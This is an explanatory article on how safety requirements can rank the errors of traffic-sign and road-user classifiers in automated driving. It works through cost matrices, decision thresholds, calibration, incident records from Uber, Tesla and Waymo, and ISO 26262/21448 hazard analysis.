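# Class-specific and failure-type-specific requirements in safety-critical image classification

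## How the errors of an image classifier can be ranked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, or label, from a fixed list. In a car, a classifier may receive the camera's picture of a traffic sign and output "stop", "priority road" or "speed limit 30". Nearly all current image classifiers are deep neural networks (DNNs), models with millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts using example pictures. Developers mostly judge such a network by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly.

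Accuracy counts all errors equally, although some are far more dangerous on the road than others. A priority-road sign means that crossing traffic has to give way, so a car that mistakes a stop sign for one may drive into a junction without braking. The reverse mistake makes the car brake unnecessarily. Errors in classifying road users also differ in severity. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the heaviest penalty for classifying a pedestrian as empty background. A safety requirement can rank errors by such differences in severity. There are several ways to express this ranking, and the choice can change which of two networks is rated safer.

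### Class probabilities and the confusion matrix

The last layer of a sign classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers read as class probabilities, and the system outputs the most probable class. For example, a muddy stop sign might receive 0.70 for "stop", 0.25 for "priority road" and 0.05 for "speed limit 30", so the output is "stop". *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale et al., 2023) describes a typical system of this kind.

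To see which mistakes a network makes, testers run it on pictures whose true class they know and count the results in a confusion matrix. Each row stands for a true class and each column for an output. The table below gives these counts for two invented networks, A and B, on 3,000 pictures, 1,000 of each sign.

| True sign | Output "stop" | Output "priority road" | Output "speed limit 30" |
|---|---|---|---|
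| Stop | A 965, B 965 | A 30, B 5 | A 5, B 30 |
| Priority road | A 5, B 30 | A 990, B 965 | A 5, B 5 |
| Speed limit 30 | A 5, B 10 | A 10, B 10 | A 985, B 980 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Network A makes 60 errors and network B makes 90, so A is more accurate (98% versus 97%).

A requirement can apply to a row, a column or a single cell of this table. A class-specific requirement concerns a row, such as all stop signs that the network misreads as anything else. Both networks misread 35 stop signs out of 1,000, so both pass a rule that allows at most 4%. A failure-type-specific requirement concerns a column or a cell. The relevant column here is "priority road", because the car goes ahead when it reads that sign. A misreads 40 other signs as "priority road" and B misreads 15. The cell for stop signs misread as "priority road" holds 30 pictures for A and 5 for B. Practitioners'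 own examples include both a misread stop sign and anything misread as "go ahead".

The counts in a column can be converted into either the share of each other sign that the network classifies as "priority road" or the share of all "priority road" outputs that are correct. The second rate is the precision of the class, 96.1% for A and 98.5% for B, and it changes with the mix of signs in the test set even if the network stays the same.

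### Weighted sums, limits and strict orders

The most common way to rank errors is to price them. The weighted risk of a network is

R = Σ p(i) · P(j|i) · C(i,j),

with the sum running over every pair of a true class i and an output j. Here p(i) is the frequency of class i among the signs that the car meets, P(j|i) is the share of class-i pictures that the network labels j, and C(i,j) is the cost of that confusion, zero where i and j are the same. The full table of C(i,j) is the cost matrix. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, treats this quantity under its textbook name, expected cost, and shows that the ordinary error rate is the special case in which every error costs 1.

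Suppose that every error has a weight of 1, except reading a stop sign as a priority road sign, which has a weight of w. The weighted total is then 30w + 30 for A and 5w + 85 for B. These are equal when 25w = 55, so w = 2.2. For anyone who considers this error more than 2.2 times as bad as any other, B is the better network, although it is less accurate.

That figure comes from a test set with equal numbers of each sign, but signs are not equally common on roads. As Ferrer points out, the formula lets engineers combine the error rates P(j|i) from the test with the frequencies p(i) they expect in use. With 10% stop signs, 30% priority roads and 60% speed limits, the break-even weight for the two networks rises from 2.2 to 5.2, because B's additional mistakes are mainly on the more common signs. Some developers instead use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates of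 all classes. Ferrer shows that this is also a weighted risk, with weights inversely proportional to class frequency. Mistakes on rare signs therefore count more, even though rarity is a poor indicator of danger.

Whether the weight applies to a whole row or a single cell matters even more than the frequencies. If every misread stop sign has weight w, not just those misread as priority road, the totals for equal frequencies become 35w + 25 for A and 35w + 55 for B, so A has the lower total for every w. B misreads 25 fewer stop signs than A as priority road, but 25 more as a speed limit. Whether B is safer therefore depends on what the car would do at a junction after reading "speed limit 30", which is determined by the car and the road and cannot be read from a confusion matrix.

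It is also easy to choose a weight without checking its consequences. Ferrer recommends dividing a network's expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input and always gives the same output. If w is set to 100 for the one cell only, a device that always outputs "stop" has a total cost of 2,000, compared with 3,030 for network A and 585 for network B. By this measure, network A does worse than a device that ignores the image, even though it is right 98% of the time. This may mean that A is a poor network, or equally that the matrix sets the cost of a false stop too low, since a car that halts at every speed-limit sign is useless and may well be hit from behind. Liu and colleagues consider it more dangerous to read a 30 mph limit as "stop" than as a 15 mph limit. Published severity tables, such as the three-level one in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version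 with Weighted Voting* (2025), offer a starting point for the weights, but severity levels only rank the errors and must still be converted into numerical costs.

Even with well-chosen weights, a sum allows a reduction in minor errors to offset an increase in dangerous ones, which is undesirable for safety. With w = 10, network B has a total of 50 + 85 = 135. If an update doubles the dangerous errors from 5 to 10 and removes 60 of the minor ones, the total falls to 100 + 25 = 125. The update is an improvement by the weighted risk, although the network now mistakes twice as many stop signs for priority road signs.

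Setting a ceiling on each failure type, P(j|i) ≤ t(i,j), excludes this kind of trade. If the ceiling for stop read as priority road is 0.5%, network B just meets it, the update fails it at 1%, and A fails it at 3%, however many speed limits they read correctly. However, all rates below a ceiling count as equally good, so 0.4% is treated the same as 0.01%. Someone also has to choose a ceiling for each kind of confusion, and there are six kinds with three classes and 1,560 with forty. Any error left without a ceiling can increase without violating the requirement.

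Engineers can combine the two forms by minimising the weighted risk among the networks that respect the limits. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) develops the theory for a wide family of such problems, in which the objective and the limits are functions of the confusion matrix. For a weighted risk alone, there is always an optimal classifier that is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. With limits, the optimum may be a randomised classifier, which chooses at random between several deterministic ones, each optimal for some cost matrix. For example, if one classifier makes the limited error at 0.3% and another makes it at 0.7% but does better on everything else, choosing between them with equal probability exactly meets a ceiling of 0.5%. A car maker would probably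 prefer the stricter classifier, despite its additional minor errors, because a random choice would be hard to justify after an accident.

The remaining form is a strict order of priorities, in which a lower one counts only once the higher ones are met. In the example, the team could require first that at most 1% of stop signs are read as priority road, then that at most 4% are misread in any way, and then the highest accuracy available. Network A fails the first requirement, so its higher accuracy does not count. The order adds something to plain limits only when no network meets every requirement, because it then determines which one to give up first. A strict order without limits is harsher, because a single dangerous error outweighs any number of minor ones. On 3,000 test pictures, a weighted sum with w above 3,000 has the same effect, because there cannot be more than 3,000 minor errors.

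Under a strict order, a small difference in the highest-ranked errors can decide which network ranks higher. With a 1% limit on dangerous errors, a network that makes 9 in 1,000 images passes and one that makes 11 fails, even if the second is much better at everything else. A difference of two images can easily be due to chance.

### Choosing the output with the lowest expected cost

Weighted risk describes a network's behaviour over many pictures. The same cost matrix can also decide what to output for a single one. Write P(i|x) for the probability that the network gives to class i when it sees picture x. The expected cost of answering j is then

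Σ P(i|x) · C(i,j), summed over the possible true classes i,

and the rule is to output the class for which this number is smallest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard statement of it (his cost matrix has the outputs in the rows, the reverse of Ferrer's layout). The rule follows from the definition of R. Weighted risk is the average of these expected costs over all pictures, and the answer to one picture does not affect the cost of another, so the lowest average comes from taking the lowest cost each time.

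With two classes, the rule becomes a threshold. Suppose misreading a stop sign as priority road has a loss of 100, the reverse error has a loss of 1, and q is the probability of "stop". The expected loss is 100q for answering "priority road" and 1 − q for answering "stop". "Stop" is therefore the right output whenever 1 − q < 100q, or q > 1/101, which is slightly less than 1%. The car should treat the sign as a stop sign even if the network gives a 98% probability that it is not one. Elkan gives the more familiar example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment even though it is probably honest.

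Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 1,000 and 10 give the same threshold as costs of 100 and 1. With equal costs, the threshold is one half and the rule reduces to picking the most probable class. *What should AI see?* (2022) concludes that a developer who never writes down a cost matrix implicitly uses one that assigns the same cost to every confusion.

With three or more classes, a rule that minimizes expected cost can choose a dangerous answer if the cost matrix sets the cost of even one error too low. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.03 for "stop", 0.92 for "priority road" and 0.05 for "speed limit 30", and every error has a cost of 1 except reading a stop sign as priority road, which has a cost of 100. The expected costs are 0.97 for answering "stop", 3.05 for "priority road" and 0.95 for "speed limit 30". The rule therefore chooses "speed limit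 30", which has a probability of only 5%, and a car that obeys it may still drive through the junction. If reading a stop sign as a speed limit also has a cost of 100, the expected cost of "speed limit 30" rises to 3.92 and the rule chooses "stop". When setting costs for a decision rule, it is usually safer to consider every way of misreading a stop sign than only the one that first comes to mind.

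Liu and colleagues tested a stricter variant of the rule on ten German traffic signs. For each possible label, they averaged the cost over the worst tenth of outcomes instead of all outcomes, then chose the label with the lowest average. They trained the network on the original pictures and tested it on versions with added noise and reduced resolution. Their method led to the right driving action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most probable class did. On coarse, noisy pictures, it often chose a sign that calls for slow, cautious driving. This is sensible behaviour, but it is also an example of a rule favouring the label with the lowest costs in the matrix. The experiment is a simulation that uses the researchers' own cost matrix, and it provides little evidence about the gain on clear pictures.

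The network itself does not have to change, because the rule replaces only the last step. The older alternative is to change the mix of training pictures so that the ordinary threshold of one half gives the same decisions. By Elkan's formula, matching a threshold of 1/101 would mean keeping one priority-road picture in a hundred. Elkan examined Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, but not deep networks. For the methods he examined, he advised against changing the mix and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

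### Calibration

All of this assumes that the classifier is calibrated, which means that among all the pictures to which it gives a probability r for some class, a share r belongs to that class. If it gives each of a thousand signs a 2% probability of being a stop sign, about twenty of them should be stop signs.

An overconfident network pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose the correct probability of "stop" for a picture is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the network raises all odds to the power 1.5. It then outputs odds of 1 to 343, or 0.3%. This is below the threshold of 1/101, so the system outputs "priority road", which has an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.98 for "stop". With this network, the system outputs "stop" only when the true odds reach about 1 to 21.5. It makes the same decisions as it would with a calibrated network if the cost of the dangerous error were lowered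 from 100 to about 21.5.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If the network raises the odds to the power 2/3, the system outputs "stop" whenever the true odds of a stop sign are at least 1 to 1,000, as if the dangerous error were 1,000 times as bad as the other, and the car brakes at many priority roads. Neither distortion shows up in the accuracy, because the most probable class stays the same.

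The standard fix for this fault is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all raw scores by one constant T before the softmax step, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out pictures. For the overconfident network above, T = 1.5 restores the correct odds exactly. The errors of real networks are less regular and differ in direction. Early studies found overconfidence, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on pictures like those they were trained on. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

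Recalibration worked poorly when the images changed. On heavily corrupted images, every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA, one of the newer networks, worse calibrated than before. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that measures that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data. Combining several networks improved calibration on both. Neither group worked with traffic signs, but fog, dirt and darkness are changes of the same general sort, and a stop sign is most likely to end up near the 1% line in those conditions.

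The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy only for the most probable class. A network with dozens of sign classes could have a very low expected calibration error and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the small probabilities that matter at a threshold of 1/101. Roschewitz and colleagues note that other scores, such as the Brier score, use the probabilities of all classes.

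The probabilities can also be wrong if class frequencies differ between training and use. A network that saw as many stop signs as priority-road signs in training produces probabilities that reflect that ratio. If it gives "stop" a probability of 2% on a road network where priority-road signs are four times as common as stop signs, the odds should be 1 to 196 instead of 1 to 49. This lowers the probability to 0.5% and changes the correct output from "stop" to "priority road". The correction assumes that the signs look the same in the training data and on the road network.

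Ferrer suggests measuring the effect of miscalibration on decisions directly, without a general calibration score. The weighted risk of decisions based on the raw probabilities is compared with the risk after recalibration on held-out pictures. The difference shows how much miscalibration increases the risk under the given cost matrix. For a threshold near 1%, the held-out set has to contain enough real stop signs to which the network assigns a very low stop-sign probability, and these are rare when the network is good.

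## Road incidents in which the kind of error mattered

A cost matrix needs a figure for the harm each error does. Accident investigations can provide evidence for these figures, because investigators can sometimes trace an error from the sensors to the brakes. In one well-documented case, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

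### A pedestrian read as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object

The car was a Volvo XC90 with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras for the automated system. Its software combined their measurements and classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). According to the NTSB's timeline, the first classification in Tempe came from the radar, the later ones came from the lidar, and none came from the cameras. In the camera recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The crash is therefore evidence about classification errors in general, and only indirectly about image classifiers.

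The class mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. For a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe.

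Predictions also relied on an object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Each time the software changed an object's class, it stopped using this history, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
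| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of the software's predictions put her in the car's path. The software then planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

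The software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle at both 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds it took her for a cyclist riding along the next lane, and the car carried on. At 1.2 seconds it took her for a cyclist directly ahead and registered an emergency. Both errors belong in the same cell of a confusion matrix, pedestrian classified as bicyclist, although only the second revealed the danger. A single penalty for that cell is an average over such situations. A confusion matrix also has no entry for a label that keeps changing. A consistent wrong label would at least have preserved the tracking history, although the label "vehicle" also led the software to predict that she would follow the lane.

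### The delay before braking

The car did not brake hard even after it detected the emergency. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

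The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when the operator took the wheel, just before it hit the woman.

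The delay accounts for only part of the harm. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. With the same maximum deceleration but the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The car had lost far more time in the preceding four seconds, when the software predicted the wrong path.

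Uber later removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The revised software also keeps the tracking history when the class changes and allows for pedestrians who cross between junctions. These changes reduce the harm from misclassifications but not their frequency. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The simulation combined better classification with better prediction, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

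The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her mobile phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Board listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk from the system's limitations, including the misclassification.

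Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, which could have served as a backup, were also inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, but it suggests that the same errors by Uber's software could have done far less harm in a car with an independent emergency brake.

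### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Rear-end collisions can also follow necessary stops, so the figure shows only that cars behind do not always stop in time.

On 16 February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Owners had complained that the cars suddenly slowed down with adaptive cruise control engaged, although the lane ahead was empty. The press and owners called this "phantom braking". *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the document that opened the inquiry, listed 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars were affected.

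NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, without any action by the manufacturer, in a second notice of the same title (2026). By then it had received 1,182 complaints. After adding the reports Tesla had received and removing duplicates, it counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. NHTSA gave the low demonstrated hazard as one reason for closing the inquiry, and added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

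In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes, did not stop completely and were not hit from behind. The harm therefore depended on how hard the car braked, how close the following traffic was and whether someone was there to intervene. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the level at which Uber's emergency rule applied. The Tesla record is evidence that brief, moderate braking does little harm in a car with a driver, but it is much weaker evidence about a driverless car that makes a full emergency stop on a motorway.

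It is also unclear what the software had misread, if anything. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data were consistent with the company's mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both details suggest a perception problem, but NHTSA did not identify a class that the software had wrongly assigned. A phantom obstacle, a wrong distance and a misread speed limit could all feel the same to the driver.

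### The Waymo school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, usually flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. A car that passes such a bus may seem to have missed the sign. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

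Waymo gave a different explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The corrected version prioritises staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

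Waymo's explanation concerns prediction and priorities, and the company did not report that the software had misclassified a bus, a light or a stop arm. It finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, but at least four violations followed, according to CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

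*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account of one of these later cases, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a human remote assistant a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. The Board has not yet determined a probable cause.

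NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, this time into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator closed its earlier evaluation and will now examine what caused the incidents after the fix, which are most of those it had identified. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The public record has not shown that the software misclassified anything in any of these cases, so they provide no evidence about the harm a misclassification causes.

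### Harm and frequency in incident records

In the weighted-risk formula, the cost C(i,j) of an error depends on what the vehicle does with the output, and the Tempe and Tesla records are evidence about that cost. At Tempe, a wrong class led to a fatal collision because of the rules for predicting movement and delaying the brakes, together with the lack of a backup. A cost estimated from that crash would be out of date for Uber's revised software, even if the network confused pedestrians with bicycles just as often. A formal hazard analysis can account for such differences by examining a malfunction in particular driving situations, while tables that rank errors on road users usually assign one level to each confusion.

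The records contain much less information about the error rates P(j|i). Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Estimating an error rate would require knowing which classes the software assigned to all those pedestrians, including the ones it misclassified without consequence. The crash records give the sequence of classes for only one pedestrian, whose case investigators examined because she died.

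Complaint counts have a similar weakness, since they depend on who notices an error and decides to report it. Complaints about unwanted braking in Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 758 by 4 May 2022, when NHTSA (2022) requested data from the company. The regulator later noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. The number of complaints at the opening is uncertain, because NHTSA gave it as 354 in 2022 and as 314 when it closed the case. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, which may reflect Tesla's software updates of early 2022, fading publicity or both. None of these counts can be converted into a rate per kilometre without the distance driven with the system engaged. Such a rate would still describe unwanted braking as a whole, because the complaints do not record which class the software had assigned.

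## A missed stop sign in a hazard analysis

Before cars are on the road and incident records become available, carmakers estimate possible harm with a hazard analysis, a systematic study of which malfunctions can lead to harm, in which situations and how severely. Two international standards guide this analysis. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards in a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough. A network that misreads a faded stop sign usually falls under ISO 21448, because the hardware and software run the network correctly.

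### From the misread sign to the junction

ISO 21448 describes how such a hazard develops in four steps. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply them to a stop sign at a junction. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern designed to mislead a network. The patch exposes a functional insufficiency, here the network's brittleness, which means that small changes to a picture can completely change the output. The network then misses the sign, which is the output insufficiency. The car may then fail to stop, which is the hazardous behaviour.

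Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch concentrate on networks that locate objects in a scene, and they exclude classifiers that give one label to a whole picture. But the four steps apply equally well to a sign classifier that receives small pictures from such a network.

A confusion matrix shows only the third step. A patch, heavy snow and an unfamiliar sign design can all cause a network to classify a stop sign as a priority road sign. All three errors count in the same cell, but they need different remedies. Training on manipulated images may protect against patches, but it will not teach the network to recognize an unfamiliar sign design. To eliminate the errors in a dangerous cell, developers therefore first have to find out what triggers them.

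The fourth step determines whether an error matters for safety. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a sign that requires stopping but was missing from the training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops and there is no hazard. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from TU Dortmund, makes the same point about perception errors in general. A limit on all misread stop signs is therefore simple but imprecise, because it counts both harmless and dangerous confusions.

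### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure (E0 to E4) describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, with E4 for situations that occur on almost every drive. Controllability (C0 to C3) describes whether the driver or other people involved can prevent the harm, with C3 for events where fewer than 90% of them could.

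The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Less critical events fall outside this scale and get the rating QM, for "quality management". The standard gives the level in a lookup table, but if all three ratings are at least 1, adding them gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. The ratings below are plausible examples for the two opposite errors.

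| Error and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign, driverless car, common type of junction | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Missed stop sign, same junction, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Missed stop sign, driverless car, situation met a few times a year | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Priority road read as stop, traffic close behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |

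The ratings rank the two failure types, but only in a few coarse steps. They also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The second row assumes the driver is watching the road, but the operator in Tempe was not.

Engineers first assign an ASIL to a vehicle-level hazardous event, such as driving through a junction without stopping. They then derive a safety goal from that event, such as stopping at every stop sign. Any misclassification that makes the car drive on threatens this goal, whether the network outputs "priority road" or "speed limit 30".

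### From an integrity level to an error rate

An ASIL mainly determines how rigorously developers have to specify, review and test the system. It does not limit how many stop signs a network may misread. The ratings behind it don't include the probability of a misreading either, because analysts assume that the malfunction occurs and rate its consequences.

ISO 26262 includes numerical targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). If a car passes five stop signs an hour, applying this target to misreadings would allow less than one error in 500 million signs. Network B from the earlier example classifies 0.5% of stop signs as priority road signs, which amounts to one error every 40 hours of driving. That rate is 2.5 million times the target.

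This comparison is misleading because hardware wears out or breaks at random, whereas a deterministic network that misreads a picture will misread it every time. The target also counts only failures that violate the safety goal. A misread stop sign violates that goal only if nothing else makes the car stop, and it causes a crash only if other traffic is in the way.

A low ASIL does not show that a component's errors are harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that even a component rated QM can contribute to a hazard under ISO 21448. That standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable but gives little numerical guidance on what counts as acceptable, so they have to derive a tolerable error rate themselves.

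### A failure-mode analysis for classifiers

The first task is to decide which errors need a limit. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this, listing every way a part can fail and working out what each failure would lead to. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* applies FMEA to misread signs, such as a limit of 60 km/h read as 120. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published a version for classifiers called C-FMEA, which Czarnecki outlines in the lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*.

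The analysis begins with a hierarchy of classes. In Czarnecki's example, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" belong to a broader foreground class, and the even broader class "any" also includes the background. A classifier that cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist can output the foreground class. He considers such broad classes easier to analyse than a full list of probabilities.

Next, the analysts use the confusion matrix to list the possible failures. The network may give a pedestrian a label that is correct but too broad, such as "pedestrian or cyclist" or "any", or it may classify the pedestrian as background or as a cyclist. It may also classify a mannequin as a pedestrian.

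The analysts then compare what the car does in each case with what it would have done given the correct class. Both depend on the driving policy, the rules that determine how the car reacts to each class. The analysts rate each deviation separately for added crash risk and for lost progress, such as an unnecessary stop. Finally, they transfer these ratings to the cases in the confusion matrix. For traffic signs, the result might look like this.

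| True sign | Output | Action of the car | Added crash risk | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stops | None | None |
| Stop | "Stop or priority road" | Slows down, ready to stop | Low | Little |
| Stop | Priority road | Drives on | High | None |
| Stop | Speed limit 30 | Drives on at up to 30 | High | None |
| Priority road | Stop | Stops unnecessarily | Low | Some |

C-FMEA rates individual cells, so it leads directly to failure-type-specific requirements. The broad class is also useful while the car is driving. In the earlier cost example, "stop or priority road" would have been a cautious answer that was also likely to be correct, unlike "speed limit 30", which the decision rule chose.

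The ratings are valid for only one driving policy, so if engineers change how the car reacts to an unclear sign, they have to repeat that part of the analysis. The matrix is also limited to confusions between defined classes. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore derives the classes themselves from legal, safety and perception requirements.

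A confusion matrix also has no entry for a stop sign that the network recognises correctly but too late. Guide words, standard prompts such as "late" or "missing", can help analysts find these failures, and *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) adapts this technique to perception. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to the process of developing a machine-learning system itself, in eleven steps starting with data collection. This can prevent mistakes in development, but it does not rank the network's confusions.

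### Hazards and attacks in one workflow

Whereas C-FMEA classifies errors by their effects, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from the network's weaknesses. Its workflow combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

The analysts first define the system, here camera-based perception that includes traffic sign recognition. They then identify how its functions could fail and what an attacker might target, and use this to derive hazards and attack scenarios. They rate the hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the attacks by impact and feasibility. The hazard analysis produces safety goals, and the threat analysis produces decisions on how to treat each risk.

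Pavlitska and colleagues carried out these steps for five limitations of DNNs: poor generalisation to new situations, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. A missed stop sign could fall under several of them, because the network may generalise poorly to an unfamiliar sign, respond too slowly because of its computing demands, or lack the robustness to recognise a manipulated sign. They rate controllability for lack of robustness as C3, because a car at SAE Level 4 or above cannot rely on a driver to take over. The resulting safety goal is to make perception robust against manipulation.

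The threat analysis includes a similar attack, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify the vehicle as empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rate the overall risk as high and recommend training the network on such attacks.

This workflow does not produce requirements for particular classes or failure types. For example, the safety goal for generalisation is reliable detection and classification in varied and unfamiliar conditions. That goal applies equally to a stop sign misclassified as a priority road sign and a bus misclassified as a truck, so it could not show whether network A or B is safer.

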